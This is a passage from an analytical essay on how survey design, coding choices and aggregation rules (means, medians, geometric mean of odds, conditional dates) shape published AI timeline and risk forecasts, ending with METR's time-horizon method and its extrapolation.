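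Superforecasters are not generally sceptical about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of a major AI-driven harm by 2050, such as an event that begins with an AI error in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the general public 35%. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts, the reverse of the XPT, so a rule of thumb such as "divide the experts' figure by eight to get the superforecasters'" would fail badly here. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance by that year of about 35% and 31% respectively. The two groups evidently disagree about how bad things can get, but hardly at all about whether AI will do serious damage.

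Whether the public gives higher probabilities than superforecasters also depends on the harm in question. The public's median for extinction in the survey that accompanied the XPT was 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure. For the lesser harm, the public's figure is 35%, half that of the superforecasters.

An older survey shows how a mixed sample can hide such differences. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how likely the long-run result was to be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

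| Group | Replies | Median 50% date | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

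Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, who presumably went because they thought the goal was achievable, gave the earliest date and the highest risk. They also had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the replies, so the date for the whole sample is the same as theirs. A survey of only the most-cited authors would have reported a date of 2050 and a risk of 8%. Across the groups, the dates vary by ten years, or about a third of the waiting time, while the risk varies by a factor of four.

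Even surveys of researchers from the same conferences can give different results. The 2019 survey mentioned in the previous section invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. Its median for "extremely bad" was 2%, while the ESPAI median for that outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. It seems more likely that small differences in who replied moved the median between round numbers than that researchers became much calmer by 2019 and then just as worried as before by 2022.

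Volunteers' forecasts can be much further from the professional average. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median risk estimate ten times that of the ESPAI researchers, although the wording explains part of that gap and the means were closer, at 50.5% and 16.2%. Half of the forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 AI forecasting survey expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the ESPAI date. They had volunteered to forecast AI progress and answered more than a year after the ESPAI respondents, so the gap reflects both who was asked and how the evidence had changed.

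### Throwing answers out

Researchers also decide which of the answers they receive to keep. For its questions about dates, the ESPAI team started with 17,793 answers and excluded about 1,360 of them, or 7.6%, under these rules:

- 568 answers were incomplete.
- 555 had probabilities that fell over time, for instance a 50% chance within ten years and 30% within twenty.
- 117 had probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities on another question.
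- 116 had no usable number for the year or the probability.

Answers that add up to 100% are ambiguous. A person who writes 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years may mean exactly that, since the chance rises over time. But they may have misunderstood the task and divided 100% among three periods. In that case they meant a 50% chance within 20 years and 100% within 50, and taking their numbers literally would make their forecast later than they intended. The team excluded such answers only if the same person had shown confusion elsewhere.

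The team also changed "2033" to 10 when a respondent entered it as a number of years, and replaced "never" with 100 million years. In 2022 it had instead replaced "never" with the largest number that any other respondent gave. The number used for "never" hardly affects the published dates, because 10,000 years and 100 million years both imply almost no chance of the event this century.

A simple average of the raw answers depends completely on whose forecasts are counted. As an earlier section noted, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Around 390 people received that version of the question, and the team replaced any answer of "never" with a large number of years. If just three people had answered "never", those replacements alone would have produced a mean of about 770,000 years. The mean probably reflects the team's choice of number far more than anybody's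 forecast.

Suppose a survey excludes some answers, and half of those that remain name a year before 2047. If it excluded 7.6%, the share among all the original answers lies between 46% and 54%, whatever the excluded people believed. If it excluded 20%, the range is 40% to 60%. Rules against impossible answers are easy to defend, but they underrepresent sceptics if sceptics are more likely to leave a box empty or refuse to give a number. ESPAI respondents most often skipped the question about when AI researchers' own jobs would be automatable, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

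### Giving some answers more weight

If a survey has too few people of some kind, researchers can count each of their answers more heavily. Respondents educated in Asia are a good test case in ESPAI, because they replied less often and also expected HLMI earlier. They were 624 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, or 39%. If they were 84% as likely to respond as the average author, their true share of the profession is about 39% / 0.84 = 46%. Correcting for this moves the combined date by roughly:

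(46% − 39%) × 11 years = 0.8 years earlier

Adjusting for industry researchers would change the median risk even less, because it was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but only about one author in ten was a woman. The ESPAI date would therefore probably change little under this kind of adjustment.

Müller and Bostrom's risk figure depends on whose forecasts are counted. Their 18% counts every reply equally, which gives the most influence to the group from conferences on artificial general intelligence. If each of the four groups counts equally, the average is 14%. If each group counts in proportion to the number of people invited, which corrects for the low response from Greece, it is 12%. Counting only the most-cited authors gives 8%. Each of these methods has some justification. Weighting works well when the sample should resemble a known population,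 but "experts on the future of AI" has no agreed membership.

Quoting only the superforecasters from the XPT is also a form of weighting, because it gives the experts a weight of zero. The usual justification is the superforecasters' record of accuracy, but that record comes from questions about ordinary events over short periods.

### Collecting predictions that people have already made

A researcher can collect what people have said in books, papers and interviews instead of running a survey. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did this in 2012 with 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues describe the best-known finding from this work, that forecasters tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast, and warn that it comes from a limited dataset.

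People often cite the pattern, in which the forecast date is always 20 years off, as proof that AI forecasts are worthless. Some current figures fit it well. The ESPAI date of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and LEAP's 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. But the ESPAI date was 45 years away in 2016, and the Metaculus median went from 50 years away in 2020 to 7 in early 2026.

The pattern could also arise without any individual being biased. Someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years has little reason to write a book about it, and a prediction for next year is embarrassing if it fails. Most publicly stated dates would then fall in between, even if opinions in the field varied much more widely.

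Building such a collection involves choices that a survey avoids:

Anyone compiling forecasts has to decide what counts as a prediction. A novel set in 2050 with intelligent robots probably doesn't count, but a company founder's remark that advanced AI is "within reach" is harder to classify. Strict rules leave few forecasts and favour people who like to give exact years.

**How words become a date.** Suppose somebody wrote in 2025 that human-level AI is "likely by 2040". The simplest rule enters 2040 as the person's 50% date. But "likely" suggests more than 50%, so the 50% date should be earlier. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, and p is the probability of arrival within the 15 years, the time until the chance reaches 50% is:

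15 × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

ESPAI's verbal scale put "likely" at 60% to 90%. With p = 60%, the answer is 11 years, or 2036. With p = 90%, it is between four and five years, or about 2030, so the same sentence has now produced three dates spread over a decade.

To avoid inventing a 50% date for each statement, AI Impacts recorded up to two years per statement when it reanalysed Armstrong and Sotala's collection. One was the latest year by which the speaker considered human-level AI less likely than not, and the other was the earliest year by which they considered it more likely than not. "Not before 2030" gives only the first, and "likely by 2040" gives only the second. The medians were 2033 and 2037, so the choice between them changed the headline figure for this collection by only four years.

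A summary of forecasts can count every statement or only one per person. The AI Futures Project published at least three updates to its timelines in 2026, so counting every statement would include its forecasters several times for that year alone, and would generally give more weight to people who change their minds in public. Counting one statement per person avoids this but requires choosing between a person's first view and their latest. The latest is better for describing current opinion, but the first is more useful for checking accuracy, since people tend to revise a forecast as the evidence comes in.

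AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. The median date in the statements was earlier, but by less than a decade. Relying on public statements therefore seems to skew dates moderately, at least in the period before 2015 that the comparison covered.

### One p(doom) list, seven medians

Lists of well-known people's p(doom) have the same problems, but worse, because the statements refer to different harms. A small example can show how much the coding matters. Six people already quoted have given numbers: Hubinger, Hinton, Amodei, Shear, Kokotajlo and Yampolskiy. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds a seventh, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high".

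Several of these are not single numbers. CBS News reported Hubinger's figure as "more than 10%", which is a lower limit, as is Nanda's. Hinton and Shear gave ranges. A compiler who wants one number per person might take each lower limit at face value, use the middle of each range, and prefer the latest statement. In order, the entries are then 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 27.5%, 70% and 99.99%, and the median is 25%. Changing one rule at a time gives these results:

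| Rule | Median |
|---|---|
| As described above | 25% |
| Use the low end of each range | 10% |
| Treat "more than 10%" as a range from 10% to 100%, and use its middle | 55% |
| Use earlier figures for Amodei (10% to 25%) and Hubinger (80%) | 27.5% |
| Enter both the earlier and the later figures | 25% |
| Add LeCun, who gave no number, as 0% | 20% |
| Keep only Hubinger and Nanda, who specified extinction | 10% |

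The rule that gives 55% applies "use the middle of the range" consistently, even though it looks silly. Some of the other choices hardly affect the median. Counting two people twice doesn't change it, and switching to earlier views moves it by 2.5 points, even though Hubinger's entry changes from 10% to 80%.

The table leaves out Paul Christiano, whose statements show the limits of any such rule. Chivers quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, which a compiler could record as 5% or 30%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano also expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and thinks that most people could die as a result. To convert this into a p(doom), a compiler would have to estimate how likely people are to build it that way and what probability to assign to "could".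 The entry would then present the compiler's estimates under Christiano's name. But omitting him means the list represents only people who are comfortable giving percentages.

No coding rule can correct for how people get onto the list. The baseline median of 25% is five times the ESPAI median, as one would expect if reporters seek out alarming numbers, since a researcher who says 0.1% rarely makes the news. But publicity may also lower the numbers people give. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reported an earlier survey of people who work on AI risk, and a commenter tried to explain why its estimates differed so much from others. The commenter suggested, among other things, that people give lower numbers when their names will be attached, and that respondents were influenced by knowing that the surveyor, Rob Bensinger, worked at MIRI. If the first suggestion is right, a list of public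 statements contains unusually worried people who each understate their worry, and we can't tell from the list which effect is larger.

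## How much does the choice of summary change the number?

Two analysts can publish different forecasts from the same survey answers, because each has to choose how to combine thousands of answers into one number. In the 2023 ESPAI data, the mean probability that machines will be able to do all human work by 2110 is about 65%, while the median is more than 80%. For 2048, the mean is higher than the median, at about 35% compared with 20%.

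### From three answers to one curve

Each ESPAI respondent gave three points on a curve. In the fixed-probabilities form, for example, the median answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues turned such answers into a headline date in three steps:

1. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gave a probability for every year.
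2. For each year, they averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves.
3. They looked up the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. For HLMI it was 2047.

The gamma distribution is a standard curve for waiting times. The cumulative curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and it has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The chance that the event arrives around t years from now is proportional to:

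t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

A larger θ stretches the curve over more years, and a larger k makes it start more slowly. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the curve reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53, which is very close to the three answers above.

Because the second step averages the researchers' curves, 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. It is not the median researcher's date, although reviews such as the one by Sarma and colleagues describe it as a median estimate, and it need not match the year when any individual researcher's curve reaches 50%.

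### Does the fitted curve matter?

The gamma distribution fits many people's answers less well than it fits those in the example. With two adjustable numbers, the curve can pass exactly through two points but usually misses the third. The ESPAI team chose the curve with the smallest squared error, the sum of (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's.

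Adamczewski noticed that this rule sometimes produces a curve that fits two points well and the third poorly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That reduced the chance of it taking longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Yet the squared error at that point is only about 0.01, the same as for a curve that gives 80%.

Adamczewski recommends a different measure of fit, called log loss:

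−[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

At this point, the 99.98% curve adds 0.53 to the log loss of a perfect fit, while a curve that gives 80% adds only 0.04. Minimizing log loss therefore discourages falsely certain fits. Squared error appears to have produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

Despite this, switching to log loss barely changed the combined curve. Adamczewski also tried "flexible" distributions that pass through all three points, and other standard families such as the Weibull, but none had a dramatic effect. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, but most of the individual fits were acceptable, and the worst ones missed the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point.

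The shape of the curve probably matters more for dates far beyond the years in the questions. The averaged curve for full automation of labor (FAOL) doesn't reach 80% until 2843. About half of the respondents gave probabilities only for years up to 2073, so their curves after that are extrapolated. A gamma curve also has to approach 100% eventually, even for a respondent who thinks the event may never happen.

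### Average or median?

The second step, combining the curves, makes much more difference. Suppose there are only three forecasters:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Middle forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Late forecaster | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| Average | 23% | 49% | 70% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Most of the probabilities for 2030 are low, so one high answer pulls the average up, while most of those for 2100 are high, so one sceptic pulls it down. The average and the median are close between those dates, but the average curve is flatter, with more probability on both very early and very late arrival. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey.

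The raw fixed-years answers show the early half of this pattern without any curve fitting:

| Event | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

Using medians instead of the averaged curve would have moved the 50% date for HLMI only three to six years later, much less than the 17-year gap between the two forms of the question. In the fixed-probabilities group, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 17 years, and the median answer was 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 34 years, and the median respondent gave 50% for year 40.

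The ends of the curve move further. Adamczewski's preferred curve uses medians and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. It reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. The averaged curve for the same pool lies halfway between the averaged HLMI and FAOL curves, so a few dates from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method are enough to compare the two rules:

| | HLMI, averaged | FAOL, averaged | Pool, averaged | Pool, median |
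|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2048 | about 50% | about 20% | about 35% | 20% |
| By 2110 | 80% | 50% | 65% | above 80% |

The average gives nearly twice the probability of early automation that the median does. It also gives a 35% chance that automation will take until after 2110, compared with less than 20% from the median.

Neither the median nor the average is clearly better. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of how to combine forecasts by language models, notes that the median is more robust to outliers, but it can be very unstable when opinion is polarised. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%. If 51% of people answered 0% and 49% answered 100%, the median would be 0% and the average 49%. If 2% of the people then switched from 0% to 100%, the median would jump to 100% while the average rose to 51%.

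Averaging has a different weakness: an average of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated, according to earlier research cited by Murphy and colleagues. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they consider 20% likely happen 20% of the time. So even if every ESPAI respondent were well calibrated, the averaged curve would not be the best use of their answers.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. Adamczewski has high confidence in the flexible distributions, but they made almost no difference.

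### Why averaging the years fails

With averages, it matters a great deal whether one combines probabilities or years. These are the fixed-probabilities group's answers for HLMI:

| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 41 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 1,310 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 457,000 years |

Respondents can name a date as far in the future as they like, but none earlier than today. As with the FAOL average in the previous section, a few answers of "never" are enough to explain the largest figure. Four such answers among the 875 respondents would produce an average of 457,000. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because someone who says "never" contributes 0% in each year.

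Setting an upper limit on answers only partly protects the average from extreme ones. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) let respondents choose any year up to 5000 and left out those who ticked "never". For a 50% chance, the median date was 2040 and the average was 2081. For a 90% chance, the median was 2075 and the average was 2183. With about 160 dates to average, one person changing their answer from 2100 to 5000 would move the average by about 18 years and not change the median.

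Collecting more answers may not make the average more reliable either. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulated data to show that averages of samples from fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common, may never stabilize. A survey of ten times as many researchers would probably include more people with extreme answers, so the average year could still change a lot.

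### The geometric mean of odds

The ordinary average of probabilities barely reflects differences between very small estimates. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first forecaster's estimate is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%.

Many forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds, which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) lists among four classical ways of combining forecasts. It works as follows:

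1. Convert each probability p into odds: o = p / (1 − p).
2. Multiply the odds of all n forecasters and take the nth root: G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).
3. Convert the result back into a probability: G / (1 + G).

Probabilities of 1% and 10% correspond to odds of 0.0101 and 0.1111. The square root of their product is 0.0335, which converts back to a probability of 3.2%. For 0.1% and 10%, the same steps give 1.0%. The more sceptical forecaster now has a large influence, which is desirable if they have good reasons for saying 0.1% but not if they are overconfident.

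Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the correct way to combine forecasts depends on where they come from. An ordinary average is right if only one of the forecasters' models of the world applies and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of odds is right if, for instance, the forecasters are repeating the same evidence. If they have independent evidence and would have given even odds without it, the correct rule is to multiply the odds without taking a root.

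For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the three rules give 55%, 57% and 63%, so the choice matters little. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, they give about 5%, 1% and 0.01%. Estimates of extinction risk are often in this low range, where the choice of rule can matter more than anything the forecasters disagree about.

AI researchers read many of the same papers, so their estimates probably don't rest on independent evidence. That makes multiplying the odds a poor choice, but it doesn't show which of the other two rules is better. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* says the usual argument for the geometric mean assumes independent, well-calibrated judgments, which is nearly the opposite of the shared evidence in Tammet and colleagues' example.

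Many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the whole result. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so the product of the odds is zero and so is the final probability, even if a thousand other people said 10%. One answer of 100% forces the result to 100%, and if both are present the formula gives no result. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values. Computers store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one, so they round very high probabilities to 100% before they round equally extreme low ones to 0%.

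One remedy is to cap extreme answers, a procedure called winsorizing. With a cap of 1%, for example, the analyst changes every answer below 1% to 1% and every answer above 99% to 99%. Here is what different rules make of three answers, 0%, 1% and 10%:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 3.7% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% |
| Geometric mean, capped at 1% | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean, capped at 0.1% | 1.0% |
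| Geometric mean, capped at 0.01% | 0.5% |

Each tenfold reduction in the cap roughly halves the result, and nothing in the data indicates where to stop. Adamczewski therefore considers the method unsuitable for a headline figure, but used it to examine the ordinary average. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary average gives roughly the same curve as a geometric mean that limits every probability to between 10% and 90%. Adamczewski thinks this limit reflects extreme distrust of respondents' answers, since the survey explicitly asked half of them when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

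### One risk question, three headlines

The summary also affects the figures for catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report the ESPAI answers on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI in several ways:

| Summary | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 14% | 9% |
| Share answering at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

Researchers' median estimate of the risk was the same in 2023 as in 2022, but their average estimate fell by more than a third. The median didn't change because answers cluster at 5% and 10%. If another 3% of respondents had answered 10% or more in 2022, that year's median would have been 10%, and the same change in opinion would have halved the median.

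The average suits a cost-benefit calculation that treats every respondent as equally likely to be right, and it makes the expected harm nearly twice as large as the median does. The median better describes a typical researcher. The share of respondents above a threshold shows how common a view is, but it depends on the threshold. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while fewer than half gave it at least a 10% chance.

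Comparisons between surveys can mislead if they mix medians and averages. Müller and Bostrom reported their dates as medians but their 18% chance of existential catastrophe as an average. The estimate seems to have fallen by more than two-thirds if that average is compared with ESPAI's median of 5%, but it only halved if compared with ESPAI's average of 9%.

Averages suit questions that ask people to divide 100% among several outcomes, because the averages also add up to 100% and medians usually don't. Among academics in the 2023 ESPAI, the medians for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. Murphy and colleagues used averages for LEAP's scenario questions for this reason, although they used medians for most of the others. A reader who takes several numbers from the same LEAP report may therefore be comparing the median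 answer to one question with the average answer to another.

### A narrow interval around a wide disagreement

ESPAI's graphs show a 95% confidence interval around the averaged curve. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recomputing the average each time. If the average hardly changes, the interval is narrow. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of people like its respondents.

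The fixed-years answers for HLMI within 20 years show how different this is from the spread of opinion. The average was 34.7%, from about 837 people. Even if everyone had answered either 0% or 100%, which is the greatest disagreement possible with that average, the standard deviation would be 47.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be:

34.7 ± 1.96 × 47.6 / √837 = 34.7 ± 3.2

The interval runs from 31.5% to 37.9% at its widest. The middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 4% to 75%, a range at least eleven times as wide.

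The interval for HLMI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as growing agreement. The number of usable answers rose from 461 to 1,714, which by itself makes the interval about half as wide.

Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves instead of showing the confidence interval. In the pooled data, this band ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Adamczewski chose the middle half because a band containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole graph.

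A band like this still leaves out each person's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues separate the two for a LEAP question about the share of US work hours in 2030 in which people will use generative AI. The median expert predicted 18%, and the report gives three ranges around that number:

| What the range describes | Range |
|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' central estimates | 9% to 30% |
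| Median experts' 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% to 28% |
| Middle half of all the experts' distributions combined | 7.3% to 34.6% |

The first range shows disagreement, the second how unsure individual experts are, and the third both together. They fit together through a rule called the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between their averages

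On this question, 53% of the variance came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them. The combined standard deviation was 22 percentage points. If the experts had all agreed on the same average but stayed equally unsure, it would have dropped only to about 16 points (22 × √0.53). Across all LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement, so a report that gives a range for only one of them typically leaves out about half of the variance.

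### Dates that assume the event will happen

A median date can also depend on whether it allows for the event never happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's median AGI date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. As the opening section showed, including this lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% and moves the median to the late 2050s.

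The size of the shift depends on the chance of arrival. If q is the probability that AGI arrives before 2100 and G(t) is the conditional curve, the unconditional curve is q × G(t). It reaches 50% when:

G(t) = 0.5 / q

With LEAP's conditional dates and straight lines between them, different values of q give these medians:

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Percentile of the conditional curve | Unconditional median |
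|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 2050 |
| 90% | 56th | about 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5th | about 2057 |
| 70% | 71st | about 2063 |
| 50% | 100th | 2100 |
| below 50% | none | none before 2100 |

Assuming that AGI will arrive this century makes little difference to the median arrival date for someone who already thinks that is nearly certain. Someone who gives it a 45% chance has no unconditional median before 2100, but can truthfully report a conditional median of 2050.

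Leaving out people who say "never" has a similar effect, because the remaining dates come only from people who expect the event. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents ticked "never" for the 50% date, too few to move the median much. For the 90% date, 16.5% (28 people) ticked it. Counting them as later than every year on the list moves the median 90% date to about the 60th percentile of the remaining dates, which is later than 2075.

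The LEAP calculation has another weakness, which is that 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate answers. The expert in the middle on the first question may not be the one in the middle on the second. Suppose a panel has three members:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it arrives | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Second expert | 80% | 90% | 72% |
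| Third expert | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' actual probabilities is 20%. In a real panel the error is probably smaller, because people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive are also likely to give later dates. If the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, the same person would be in the middle each time, and multiplying the medians would give the correct median.

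*Thumb on the Scale* (2026) describes a case from wargaming in which this problem was common. Four judges rated each proposed action with two linked numbers, a difficulty and a modifier, which together implied a probability of success. Taking the median of each number separately produced pairs that no judge had given. A better rule turned each judge's pair into a probability and then took the median. The two rules gave different difficulties on 307 of 378 rulings. The Forecasting Research Institute could likewise use its individual answers to work out each expert's unconditional curve before combining the curves.

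## Are forecasts computed from models and trends less fragile?

Forecasts computed from models disagree widely, even though they have no respondents who could distort them by misreading a question or ignoring an invitation. In 2023 Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla collected published forecasts of transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median dates from the computed models ranged from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, so the longest wait from 2023 was more than 30 times the shortest. In that year's ESPAI, the wait for full automation of labor was only about four times the wait for high-level machine intelligence.

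The best-known newer models extrapolate a measured trend, usually METR's time horizon, and the dates they forecast are much closer together. Whether these forecasts are less fragile depends on how METR measures the trend and what forecasters add to it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

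1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times without help, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length.

For a task of length t, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

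A task of length h gives p = 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the stricter measure:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when the slope β is 1 and 1.2 hours when β is 0.6.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear criteria for success. The human testers had about five years of experience on average but no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always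 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How much do the horizons depend on the analysis?

METR (2026) checked how other reasonable choices would have changed its results, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last column below shows how far each change would shift a forecast date, assuming horizons double every four months.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in a forecast date |
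|---|---|---|
| A different mix of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |
| Another success curve | down by up to 35% | up to 2.5 months later |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | down 40% | 3 months later |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | down about 30%, possibly 0% to 60% | 2 months later, possibly 0 to 5 |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | down 10% to 15% | less than a month later |

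The shifts are small because the trend is steep. If a horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time.

Because of the choice of curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its performance improves. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person a few minutes, and those failures flattened the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

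*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, also found that the trend is more stable than the horizons themselves. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between testers, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which could make the doubling time wrong.

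Changing the definition can have a far larger effect on the horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses that of the human testers. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost caught up with the testers, so its horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date of human-level performance on these tasks moves only from early to late 2026.

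Errors do more damage when they affect only the newest models, because they also bend the trend. Suppose horizons seem to have doubled six times in two years, or once every four months. If the newest model's true horizon is 40% lower, there were only 5.3 doublings, and each took 4.6 months. A target that had seemed 23 months away is then about 30 months away. (A trend fitted to many models would bend less than this one, which uses only two points.)

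This kind of error is a risk because METR has had few tasks hard enough for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that most of the frontier progress in 2025 was in time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection that January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

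A related measure shows how wrong a fit can be without hard tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task OpenAI's model can do without writing out its reasoning. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, all scored as failures, cut the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals about a year of progress.

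Statisticians have also questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let a task's difficulty for AI depend on its length more flexibly than METR does, and their curves predicted held-out results better. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

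Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than those in the collection, which took up to 30 hours. An extrapolation to month-long tasks depends on that relation staying the same. If there is another range where difficulty rises little with length, horizons could jump with little real improvement, while a range where it rises steeply could hold them back for years.

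### From a horizon to a date

Once the trend is given, the forecast takes one line:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 54 times longer, so reaching it would take 5.75 doublings. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months if it doubles every seven, as it did on average between 2019 and early 2025. Raising the target to a working year of 2,000 hours adds 3.6 doublings, or another 14 to 25 months.

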